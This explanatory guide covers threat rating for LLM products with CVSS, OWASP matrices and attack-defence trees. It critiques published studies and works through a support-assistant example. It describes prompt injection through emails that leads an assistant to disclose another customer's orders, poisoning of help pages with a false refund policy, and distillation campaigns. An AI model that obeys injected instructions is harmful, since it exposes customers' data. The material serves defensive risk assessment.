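Some differences between scenarios don't affect the score. Moia and colleagues point out that an insider threat gets the same CVSS score whether the model runs on the company's premises or in a third party's cloud. It is more likely in the cloud, where the provider's staff may have access as well as the company's own. The score reflects the privileges an attacker needs, but not how many people have them. The support team can record that number next to the vector and use it to rank threats with equal scores.

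Token wasting shows why the team also has to record the vector. Moia and colleagues write that its score is higher for the on-device chatbot than in the catalogue because the privileges required changed from high to none. But their tables show the score falling from 6.9 to 4.8. The catalogue vector also already lists the privileges required as none, so they could not have changed from high.

Perhaps the sentence describes an earlier draft. If the catalogue vector had required high privileges, its score would have been 6.2, and changing the value to none would have raised it to 6.9. Readers can't check, because the scenario tables give scores without vectors. A score of 4.8 fits very different judgements, including these two:

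| Vector, in the order AV/AC/PR/UI/S/C/I/A | Privileges required | Score |
|---|---|---|
| N/H/N/N/U/L/N/L | None | 4.8 |
| N/L/H/R/C/L/N/L | High | 4.8 |

A colleague who sees only the 4.8 can't tell whether an administrator or a stranger could carry out the attack.

For the support assistant, the team might rescore the threat of a false refund policy in the document store. The catalogue gives poisoning of a document store the vector N/H/L/N/U/N/L/L, which scores 4.2. But any employee with editing rights can change a live help page and nobody reviews the change, so the attack complexity is low. The false policy would reach every customer who asks about refunds, so the team rates the integrity impact high. It rates the availability impact as none because the assistant keeps working. The new vector, N/L/L/N/U/N/H/N, scores 6.5.

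### Draw the attack as a tree

That 6.5 is for an attacker who already has an employee's editing rights. An outsider would first have to steal a password. A rating for the edited page alone leaves out this step, but an attack tree includes it. The attacker's goal is at the top of the tree, the branches below are different ways to reach it, and the lowest points, called leaves, are single steps.

Three connectors join the steps. OR means any one step is enough, AND means the attacker needs all of them, and sequential AND means the attacker needs all of them in a given order. *Attack Trees with Sequential Conjunction* (2015) formally defined sequential AND.

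An attack-defence tree also shows the defender's measures. The survey *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013) credits the idea to Kordy and colleagues and notes that an attacker can counter a defence. For example, if the support company has employees approve refunds, the team could add a branch in which a fraudster sends so many plausible requests that the employees stop reading them.

The analyst needs to assign values only to the basic steps, which are the leaves of the tree. *Quantitative Questions on Attack-Defense Trees* (2012) describes a fixed procedure that then works up from the leaves to calculate a value for the goal. The result depends on the rules for combining values, and those rules are the part of the healthcare study most open to question.

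### How to score a path

Nagaraja and Bahsi drew one tree for each of three goals: interfering with medical procedures, leaking health records, and blocking access to those records. They divide each path into preconditions, which give the attacker a foothold, and an execution step, which uses it. For prompt injection, the precondition is control of some channel into the prompt, such as a stolen session or a hijacked computer, and the execution step is the injection itself.

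Each leaf gets a CVSS 3.1 exploitability score. The system may not exist yet, so the analyst borrows the ratings of a published flaw that is exploited with the same technique and requires similar access. If several flaws fit, the analyst takes the most exploitable. If none do, which is common for attacks specific to LLMs, the analyst adapts the ratings of a similar flaw and writes down why.

The scores combine like this:

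| Connector | Exploitability | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OR | The maximum of the branches | The attacker picks the easiest way |
| AND | The minimum of the branches | The hardest step sets the difficulty |
| Precondition, then execution | The minimum of the two | The attacker needs both |

Impact is counted only once, at the goal. A hijacked session may lead to a leaked record or a false diagnosis, and the session is equally easy to hijack in both cases. Giving the hijacking its own impact score would count the harm twice on any path that includes it. The final score is therefore the path's exploitability plus the goal's impact, rounded up as in the ordinary CVSS formula.

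The paper's toy example has two alternative preconditions, with exploitability scores of 2.8 and 1.6. The attacker picks the easier one, so the preconditions together score 2.8. The execution step scores 2.1, so the path's exploitability is min(2.8, 2.1) = 2.1. The attacker's goal is a leak with high confidentiality impact and no other loss, which scores 3.60. The path's overall score is 2.1 + 3.60 = 5.7, or medium.

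### A rule that rewards the defender for extra ways in

The 2.1 in that example also depends on a rule for attack complexity. Nagaraja and Bahsi reason that a stable foothold makes the next step easier than a fragile one does, so they replace the attack complexity of the execution step with the complexity that most of the preconditions have. In a tie, they use high complexity. The toy example is a tie because it has one low-complexity and one high-complexity precondition, although the paper calls the majority "tie-free".

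The idea is sensible, but the majority rule can give absurd results. Suppose an attacker has one way in, with low complexity and an exploitability of 2.8. The execution step scores 2.8 at low complexity and 1.6 at high complexity. The path's exploitability is 2.8. Now the team discovers a second, harder way in, with high complexity and an exploitability of 1.6:

| | One way in | Two ways in |
|---|---|---|
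| Easiest precondition | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Majority complexity | Low | High, because of the tie |
| Execution step | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| Path exploitability | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| Score with an impact of 3.60 | 6.5 | 5.3 |

The path now looks safer, even though the attacker has gained an option and can ignore it. Nagaraja and Bahsi call the tie rule conservative, which in risk assessment normally means leaning towards the worse outcome, but high complexity lowers the score.

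The same problem affects their example of a defence. The attacker has two ways in, both with low complexity, and the defender makes one of them harder. The tie rule then lowers the score of the execution step, even though the other way in is still as easy to use.

The result also depends on how finely the analyst divides the list of preconditions. With two low-complexity preconditions and one high-complexity one, the majority is low. If the analyst splits the high-complexity precondition into three variants, the majority becomes high, although nothing about the system has changed. *Attack Trees with Sequential Conjunction* states that equivalent trees should get the same value, and this result violates that principle.

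The team can keep the idea and drop the vote. It scores each way in together with the execution step that would follow it, and then takes the maximum:

E(path) = max over *i* of min(E(*pᵢ*), E(*V* after *pᵢ*))

Here *pᵢ* is one precondition and *V* is the execution step. In the example above, the corrected formula gives 2.8 both before and after the discovery. Another way in can raise the score or leave it unchanged, but never lower it. The correction does not change the published scores for the healthcare assistant's prompt-injection path, with and without defences.

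### What the healthcare trees showed

The three trees have 15 main branches, and 13 of them score 7.5:

| Goal | Branches that score 7.5 | Branches that score less |
|---|---|---|
| Interfere with medical procedures | Prompt injection, session mismanagement, orchestration errors, model tampering | Intercepted web session (5.9) |
| Leak health records | Compromised user session, compromised LLM session, leaks from training data | None |
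| Block access to records | Orchestrator abuse, resource exhaustion, failure of outside tools, prompt injection, model tampering, access control abuse | Prompt flooding (6.5) |

Nagaraja and Bahsi's scores before treatment don't show that scoring whole paths separates LLM threats better than scoring single attacks, as they had hoped it would. Mansour Bahar and Wazan had found that CVSS scores for single attacks separate these threats poorly. Nagaraja and Bahsi attribute the tied scores to choosing attacks that anyone can launch over a network and to giving each goal one high impact and no others. They use the scores mainly to compare defences, and rely on the trees to show where the weaknesses are.

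The trees are more useful for finding shared weaknesses. Weak authentication appears as a precondition in ten of the 15 branches, including all seven ways to block access. But in those seven branches, attackers can exploit unthrottled interfaces just as easily (both have an exploitability of 3.89), so strengthening authentication alone would not change the scores. A team looking for one fix that blocks many attacks should therefore check that attackers have no equally easy alternative.

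The borrowed ratings can also mislead. In the prompt-injection tree, hijacking a clinician's computer is rated easier (3.89) than misusing an account the attacker already has (2.84), which is hardly plausible. The hijacking score comes from published flaws that need no login, and it doesn't account for the chance that the clinician's computer has no such flaw.

An attacker who wants a doctor to accept a dangerous dose also has to make the dose look plausible. This takes some medical knowledge, which CVSS doesn't account for. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems*, the companion study of the same three goals, instead multiplies likelihood by impact and includes specialised knowledge in its assessment of feasibility.

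### Compare defences by cost

In this method, a defence changes one or more letters in a step's vector. Multi-factor authentication, for example, raises the privileges required from low to high, which cuts the exploitability of a clinician's stolen login from 2.84 to 1.23. Human approval changes user interaction from none to required. The analyst then recalculates the path.

Nagaraja and Bahsi give each defence a cost level from 1 to 4. At level 1, a single engineer changes a setting and users don't notice. Level 4 is an organisation-wide programme with new infrastructure or lasting work for staff. They compared four plans for the prompt-injection path:

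| Plan | Measures | Path exploitability | Score | Cost levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | None | 3.89 | 7.5 | None |
| Harden one way in | Tie each session to an approved device | 2.84 | 6.5 | 3 |
| Harden every way in | Six measures, including multi-factor authentication and API keys with narrower permissions | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–3 |
| Harden the injection step | Normalise text, separate instructions from data, block attempts to override instructions | 2.22 | 5.9 | 1–3 |
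| Harden both | The six measures, plus human approval of high-impact actions | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–4 |

Hardening one entry point helps little because the attacker switches to another. Hardening the injection step helps more, and some of the measures for doing so are cheap. For orchestration errors, where an attacker tampers with the program that assigns tasks, guarding the execution step alone lowers the score to 5.3, the same as hardening everything.

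The cost column gives the range of cost levels among a plan's measures, not their total. Hardening every entry point is therefore rated no higher than hardening one, although it takes six measures instead of one. A team with a fixed budget should estimate the working days for each measure and add them up.

The score reductions are also assumptions. Nobody attacked the healthcare assistant to test whether normalising text makes injection a high-complexity attack. Published base scores leave out defences specific to one target, so the team shouldn't compare them with the scores in this table. Moia and colleagues list measuring combined defences, including their costs, as an open problem.

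Human approval appears to add nothing in the last plan, because the path's score is the minimum of two steps and the way in already scores 1.62. Nagaraja and Bahsi see this as a strength because it stops a company from paying twice for the same reduction, but that holds only if the existing defence works as well as the team expects. If each of two independent barriers lets through one attack in ten, together they let through one in a hundred, yet under the minimum rule the second barrier doesn't lower the score. For an action as serious as changing a patient's medication, the second barrier may well be worth adding.

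Monitoring and logging get no credit either, since they don't make an attack harder. Nagaraja and Bahsi acknowledge that both measures limit the damage, and discuss them separately from the score.

### A small tree for the support assistant

The support team can now ask how a stranger might learn another customer's address. The email-disclosure threat is one way. A fraudster could also forge a customer's address, or steal an employee's login and search the orders directly:

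| Path | Way in | Next step | Path exploitability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injection | Send an email (N/L/N/N, 3.89) | The model requests another customer's order (N/L/N/N, 3.89) | 3.89 | 7.5 |
| Forged sender | Find out a customer's email address and forge it (N/H/N/N, 2.22) | The program replies to the return address in the email (N/L/N/N, 3.89) | 2.22 | 5.9 |
| Stolen login | Trick an employee into revealing a password (N/L/N/R, 2.84) | Search the orders with an ordinary staff account (N/L/L/N, 2.84) | 2.84 | 6.5 |

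The four letters give the attack vector, complexity, privileges and user interaction. Every path has an impact of 3.60 because it causes a high loss of confidentiality. The injection path scores 7.5 rather than the earlier 8.2 because the tree counts only the leaked address. The paths are alternatives, so the goal takes their highest score, 7.5.

The team considers two defences. It could add a filter that screens incoming emails for hidden instructions, at cost level 2 or 3. Or it could make a small code change, at cost level 1 or 2, so that the program returns only the sender's own orders.

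| | Injection | Forged sender | Stolen login | Goal | Cost level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 7.5 | 5.9 | 6.5 | 7.5 | None |
| Email filter | 5.9 | 5.9 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 2–3 |
| Lookup limited to the sender's own orders | Removed | 5.9 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 1–2 |

The two defences give the goal the same rating, but the 5.9 for the filter assumes that it makes injection a high-complexity attack. If the filter stops 95% of hostile emails and attempts are independent, a fraudster who sends 60 of them still has a 95% chance of getting at least one through. The team might reasonably leave the complexity low, in which case the goal stays at 7.5. Limiting the lookup doesn't depend on recognising hostile text, and the tree already counts forged addresses as a separate path.

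The limited lookup is therefore cheaper and at least as effective, so the team can drop the filter from this comparison. *Attack-Defense Trees with Offensive and Defensive Attributes (with Appendix)* (2025) uses a Pareto front for the general case, the set of options that no other option beats on one count without doing worse on another. This is useful when a company has many possible defences and doesn't want to combine cost and security into one number.

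With the lookup limited, the stolen login becomes the easiest path. Multi-factor authentication for staff might raise the complexity of stealing a login to high, which would lower that path's score to 5.3 and leave the forged sender with the highest score, 5.9. Adding multi-factor authentication would probably be a level 3 project, as in the healthcare study.

The fix already proposed for forged senders is to send order details only to the address on the customer's account. This is another small code change, and it closes that path completely. But if the team made this change before introducing multi-factor authentication, the goal's score would stay at 6.5, because the stolen login would still be the easiest path. A team that looked only at the goal's score would put off an easy fix that removes one way to steal addresses, so it should keep the score of every path, not just the highest.

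Drawing the tree by hand works for three paths. If the company adds more agents, the paths will multiply and share steps, and software can help. *ATAG* (2025) models applications built from LLM agents as attack graphs, in which paths can share steps. It extends each path one step at a time, gives it the risk score of its final goal, and lists the riskiest paths first.

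## Check the ratings and keep them current

The support team now has scores for its main threats and for the paths an attacker could take. Before it uses them to decide where to spend money, it should check whether the scores differ enough to rank its threats, whether a second analyst would give the same scores, and whether they match what attackers have done.

### Do the scores tell threats apart?

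In December 2024, Mansour Bahar and Wazan tested this for attacks on LLMs. They collected 56 attacks, eight in each of seven classes: white-box jailbreaks, black-box jailbreaks, prompt injection, evasion, model extraction, model inference and poisoning. Three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity AI) rated every attack with DREAD, CVSS, OWASP and SSVC. The researchers averaged the three answers for each factor and reviewed the models' reasoning.

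They then measured how much each factor varied. For DREAD and OWASP, which use numbers, they divided the standard deviation by the mean to get a coefficient of variation. For CVSS and SSVC, which use categories, they calculated the entropy:

H = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*

Here *pᵢ* is the share of attacks that got value *i*. Entropy is 0 if every attack gets the same value and 1 if two values split the attacks evenly. For example, seven of the eight poisoning attacks had the attack vector "network", which gives an entropy of 0.54.

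| Method | Varied little | Varied more |
|---|---|---|
| DREAD | Damage: below 10% in five of the seven classes | Reproducibility: 18% among white-box jailbreaks |
| CVSS | Attack vector: "network" for 55 of the 56 attacks | Attack complexity |
| OWASP | Skill, motive, opportunity, size of the group | Loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability |
| SSVC | Exploitation: 53 attacks had a public proof of concept | Technical and public-safety impact, slightly |

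Mansour Bahar and Wazan concluded that existing methods are inadequate for rating attacks on LLMs. They called for new methods that have more levels per factor and include the attack's success rate.

The detailed results support the suspicion that the raters caused some of this uniformity. Llama gave seven of the eight white-box jailbreaks the same CVSS vector. Averaging also hid disagreement between the models. For the first of those jailbreaks, one model rated the confidentiality impact high and the other two rated it none, so the combined rating was "low", which no model had chosen. For one prompt injection, the three models' scores were medium, high and critical, and the combined vector's score was critical.

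The researchers checked their procedure on nine older software flaws, and the combined CVSS letters matched the official ones for seven. But the official ratings were already public, so the models may have learned them in training.

The choice of attacks also affects how much the scores vary. Nearly all of the 56 attacks target models that people reach over a network, so their attack vector ratings could hardly vary. Moia and colleagues did their own rating, which included attacks on hardware, and their CVSS scores ran from 1.8 to 8.5. CVSS therefore seems able to separate different kinds of attack on an LLM system, even though many of the jailbreak prompts tied.

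Variation is also a poor measure of quality by itself. The highest coefficient of variation in the OWASP results, 83%, is for a factor on which all eight attacks scored 0 or 1. A metric rated "network" 55 times may be accurate, but it doesn't help rank the attacks.

Scoring whole attack paths instead of single attacks did not solve the problem for Nagaraja and Bahsi, because most of their paths tied too.

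The support team can run a simpler test by sorting its threats by vector and checking the ties. If two tied threats give an attacker the same access and do the same harm, the tie is correct, and the team can order them by cost of repair or by the number of customers affected. If the access or the harm differs, someone has described at least one of the threats too vaguely to rate it.

### Would another analyst agree?

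*Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) studied this question with 196 people who use CVSS at work. Each participant rated four of eight common flaws using version 3.1. None of the flaws involved an LLM. The study focused on attack vector, user interaction and scope, the metrics that experts had said cause the most arguments.

Participants rated Scope least consistently. For each of the five flaws where the researchers compared Scope ratings, about 60% of participants chose "unchanged" and 40% chose "changed". One participant wrote, "If you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses." Ratings of User interaction were little more consistent for a flaw that runs an attacker's script whenever someone opens a page on an affected website. The official guidance counts opening the page as user interaction, but only 58% of participants did.

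Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated two of the same flaws again, and 68% of them changed the severity of at least one. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 (43%) changed. An analyst who rates alone may therefore disagree with their own earlier ratings almost as easily as with a colleague.

The support team has an advantage over these participants because it knows what its own database contains. The participants complained about missing context far more often for the impact metrics (67 comments) than for scope (nine). Scope remains a problem, and it was one of the two metrics on which EchoLeak's published ratings differed.

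Participants who had used CVSS for longer were no more accurate, and neither were those who believed they knew the documentation well. Those who consulted the documentation while rating were more accurate, as were those who correctly answered questions about its difficult cases. Personal factors together explained only about 12% of the differences in accuracy, and careful people may be more likely to look things up. But consulting the documentation takes almost no effort, and over 30% of participants had never done so.

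One participant admitted choosing "physical" for the attack vector because it lowered the score to what felt right. The support team can prevent this by having raters write down their letter ratings before anyone calculates a score.

### Language models as raters

A small company that uses a language model as its second analyst may often get the wrong severity rating from it. *Narratives Mislead* (Feng, Li and Zhang, 2026) tested eight models on 240 reports from a bug bounty platform, each with a CVSS vector that the vendor and the person reporting the flaw had agreed on. With the best prompt, a model got the severity label right for 49.6% of the reports, while always answering "medium" would have been right for 39.2%. A fine-tuned small model reached 56.3%, but that figure is optimistic because the researchers picked the configuration using the same reports.

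Most of the errors were overestimates. Every model overestimated the severity of at least 45% of the reports, whatever the prompt. When the prompt included a worked example, no model recognised more than one of the 25 low-severity flaws as such.

Feng and colleagues trace this to three errors. The models treated possible harm in a report as demonstrated harm, mistook extensive damage for a change of scope, and assumed the worst case when information was missing. The first error is a particular danger in threat modelling because every entry in a threat model describes something that could happen.

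All eight models date from early 2025 or before, so current ones may do better. The researchers tried a frontier model on only four reports. In one, it inferred an account takeover that the report never claimed, and scored the flaw 6.1. When they rewrote the report to separate the claims from the observed effects, the score fell to 4.2. For three of those four reports, two published human ratings also disagreed with each other.

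*From Description to Score* (2025) tested newer models on individual metrics. GPT-5 chose the right integrity impact 78% of the time, against a baseline of 37%, and the right privileges 72% of the time, against 50%. That accuracy is useful, but a vector needs values for eight metrics. If a model got each one right 78% of the time and its errors were independent, only 14% of its vectors would be completely correct.

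Models also miscalculate scores. In *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models* (2026), an untrained model's stated score matched its own vector in only 3.4% of cases. Mansour Bahar and Wazan's tables similarly list 8.2 for Llama's rating of five jailbreaks, although its vector, the same one Microsoft gave EchoLeak, scores 9.3.

A CVSS calculator corrects errors in a model's arithmetic, but not errors in the vector it is given. In the 2026 study, calculating the severity label from the model's vector raised the label's accuracy from 20.8% to 43.5%. But the calculated scores differed from the official ones by an average of 2.08 points, compared with 1.58 for the scores the model generated directly.

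The support team could reasonably show a model the finished vector and ask which letters the model would change and why. The team shouldn't count the model as a rater or average its answers with the raters' answers.

### How a matrix can rank threats backwards

Two analysts can agree on every judgement and still get a bad ranking if the method combines those judgements badly. Louis Anthony Cox, a risk analyst, argued in 2008 that a risk matrix can do worse than chance. A matrix with two levels on each side is enough to show how. Suppose a likelihood of 50% a year or more counts as high, and so does a loss of $50,000 or more. A threat is "high" if both are high, "medium" if one is, and "low" if neither is:

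| Threat | Likelihood in a year | Loss | Matrix label | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | $35,000 | Low | $14,000 |
| B | 35% | $40,000 | Low | $14,000 |
| C | 65% | $10,000 | Medium | $6,500 |
| D | 10% | $65,000 | Medium | $6,500 |

Both medium threats have a smaller expected loss than either low one, so a team that used the matrix to choose between a medium and a low threat would always pick the one with the smaller expected loss. Choosing at random would pick the larger one half the time.

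The ranking reverses because the more likely threats in this list do less damage and each label covers a wide range. Threats to LLM products may often follow this pattern, since many people try jailbreaks that do little harm and few could steal a model's weights. The reversal here doesn't show that the OWASP matrix ranks any particular list backwards. Its three bands leave less room for this error than two do, though a small difference near the edge of a band can still change a threat's rating.

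Multiplying the scores instead of using a matrix brings a different problem, because the ranking can depend on which numbers the team picks for the levels. Suppose a team scores likelihood and impact as 1, 2 or 3. A threat with 2 for both gets 4 and ranks above one with a likelihood of 1 and an impact of 3, which gets 3. The numbers only put the levels in order, so the team could just as well score the top level as 5. The second threat would then get 5 and rank first, although nobody had changed their mind about either threat.

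Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, discusses 24 such problems and recommends replacing matrices with fully quantitative methods. For refund fraud, the support team could try this:

expected yearly loss = attempts × success rate × average refund

With 50 to 500 attempts, a success rate of 1% to 5% and an average refund of $100, the loss is between $50 and $2,500. That is a wide range, but the team can compare it with the cost of a fix.

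Krisper's advice is harder to follow for the email-disclosure threat, because the team would have to invent a price for a stranger's email address. A severity label is less misleading than an invented price, provided the team uses it only to sort threats into rough groups.

### A rating that events overtook

Moia and colleagues rated copying a model through queries as low severity under OWASP, with a likelihood of 5.4 and an impact of 2.5 (score string `640691989001`). In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers of doing this to its Claude models on a large scale. Companies commonly use this technique, called distillation, to make smaller versions of their own models, but Anthropic's terms forbid others to use it on Claude.

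According to Anthropic, the three used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and generated over 16 million exchanges:

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 |

They bought access through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced any that Anthropic banned. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

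These accusations come from one company, Anthropic, which used the same post to argue for export controls on chips. None of the three companies it accused had publicly responded when TechInformed reported the story. Anthropic also did not measure how good the resulting copies were. But according to Just Security, OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a US congressional committee. A rating depends more on whether such campaigns happen than on who runs them.

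For the developer of a leading model, five of the twelve scores now look wrong:

| Factor | Old score | New score | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | 4, possible reward | 9, high reward | Competitors went to great lengths to do it |
| Opportunity | 0, full access or expensive resources | 4, special access | Resellers supply the accounts |
| Ease of exploit | 1, theoretical | 3, difficult | It has happened, but took organisation |
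| Intrusion detection | 8, logged without review | 3, logged and reviewed | Anthropic caught one campaign while it was running |
| Loss of accountability | 1, fully traceable | 7, possibly traceable | Tracing the accounts took detective work |

The likelihood rises to 49 ÷ 8 = 6.1 (high) and the impact to 16 ÷ 4 = 4.0 (medium), so the severity goes from low to high.

The motive score was the most serious mistake, because correcting it alone would have raised the likelihood to 6.0 and the label to medium. The "theoretical" rating is also plainly out of date, but correcting only that would have left the label at low. The accountability score is more debatable, because Anthropic says it traced some accounts to individual researchers. If that score stayed at 1, the new label would be medium, since averaging would still hide a total loss of confidentiality.

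This news barely changes the CVSS score. Moia and colleagues gave the threat 5.3, and a base score doesn't account for motive or past attacks. An analyst could argue that repeated success makes the attack complexity low, but that raises the score only to 6.5, which is still medium.

The support company shouldn't copy the new OWASP rating. Anyone can download its base model, the fine-tuned version covers little beyond refunds and product manuals, and the mail server would have trouble handling a million emails long before a competitor learned much. The team can leave motive at 4 or lower it to 1, and note that it considered the news.

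A single case can't show whether a method's ratings are generally right, so the team can record, for every incident and near miss, how the threat was rated beforehand. If several incidents come from threats rated low, the team should look for a factor those ratings share.

### Two raters and a range

Two people should rate each important threat separately, from the same written description and with the scoring guide open. They should then compare letters, because similar scores can hide different judgements. Suppose they rate the email-disclosure threat with CVSS 3.1:

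| | Scope | Integrity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rater | Unchanged | Low | 8.2 |
| Second rater | Changed | None | 8.6 |
| Lowest combination of their answers | Unchanged | None | 7.5 |
| Highest combination of their answers | Changed | Low | 9.3 |

The raters disagree about two letters, and their answers allow scores from 7.5 to 9.3. They might miss this because their own scores differ by only 0.4.

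Facts can settle some disagreements. For example, no other program uses the assistant's copy of the orders, so the scope is unchanged and the range shrinks to 7.5–8.2. The raters may never agree on whether a reply dictated by a fraudster counts as a loss of integrity, but the threat is high either way, so they can record the range and move on. If a range crosses the threshold at which the company acts, the team should run a test or ask whoever owns the system. If it still has no answer, it should plan for the upper end.

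After rating 20 or so threats, the team can check which metrics cause trouble. Simple percentages can flatter the raters when one value dominates. Suppose each rater gives 19 of 20 threats the attack vector "network" but they pick different exceptions. They agree on 18 threats, or 90%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for chance:

κ = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) ÷ (1 − *pₑ*)

Here *pₒ* is the observed agreement and *pₑ* is the agreement expected by chance, 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. Kappa is therefore about −0.05, which means agreement is slightly worse than chance. For a metric with a low kappa, the team should review the disputed threats and write a rule for scoring them, such as "a database that another program also uses counts as a change of scope".

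Each entry should keep both raters' vectors and reasons, the date, the scenario string and the model version. Without these, nobody can tell later whether a score changed because the danger changed or because someone else rated it.

### When to rate again

A rating describes the product as it was on the day someone wrote it down. The team can name in advance the changes that reopen one:

| Change | What to check | Example for the support assistant |
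|---|---|---|
| The model | Success rate, and so attack complexity | After each monthly retraining, the team resends its saved hostile emails |
| Tools | New threats, and the impact of old ones | The order lookup made the email-disclosure threat possible |
| Permissions | Impact | If the lookup account could also change addresses, the integrity impact would be high and the score would rise from 8.2 to 9.1 |
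| Neighbouring systems | Scope | If the warehouse started using the same copy of the orders, the score would rise to 9.3 |
| Human checks | Any credit given for approval | Employees start approving refunds without reading them |
| Attack evidence | Motive, ease of exploit, awareness, exploit maturity | Someone publishes a working attack on a similar assistant |

The team doesn't need to review every threat after each monthly retraining. If the saved emails succeed about as often as before, the team can keep the ratings that depend on them. It should add new attacks to the collection from time to time, because a model may learn to resist only the old wording.

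Changes to tools and permissions are easier to miss, because the developer who makes them may never have seen the threat model. The company could require anyone who adds a function or widens an account's access to list the threats this affects before the change goes live. One person should also be assigned to follow news of attacks, because that job doesn't naturally fall to anyone.

The team will still miss some changes. Twice a year, the two raters could score five or six threats again without looking at the old vectors. If the letters differ and the product hasn't changed, the raters have drifted and the house rules need revising. If the product has changed, the team has found a trigger that nobody reported.
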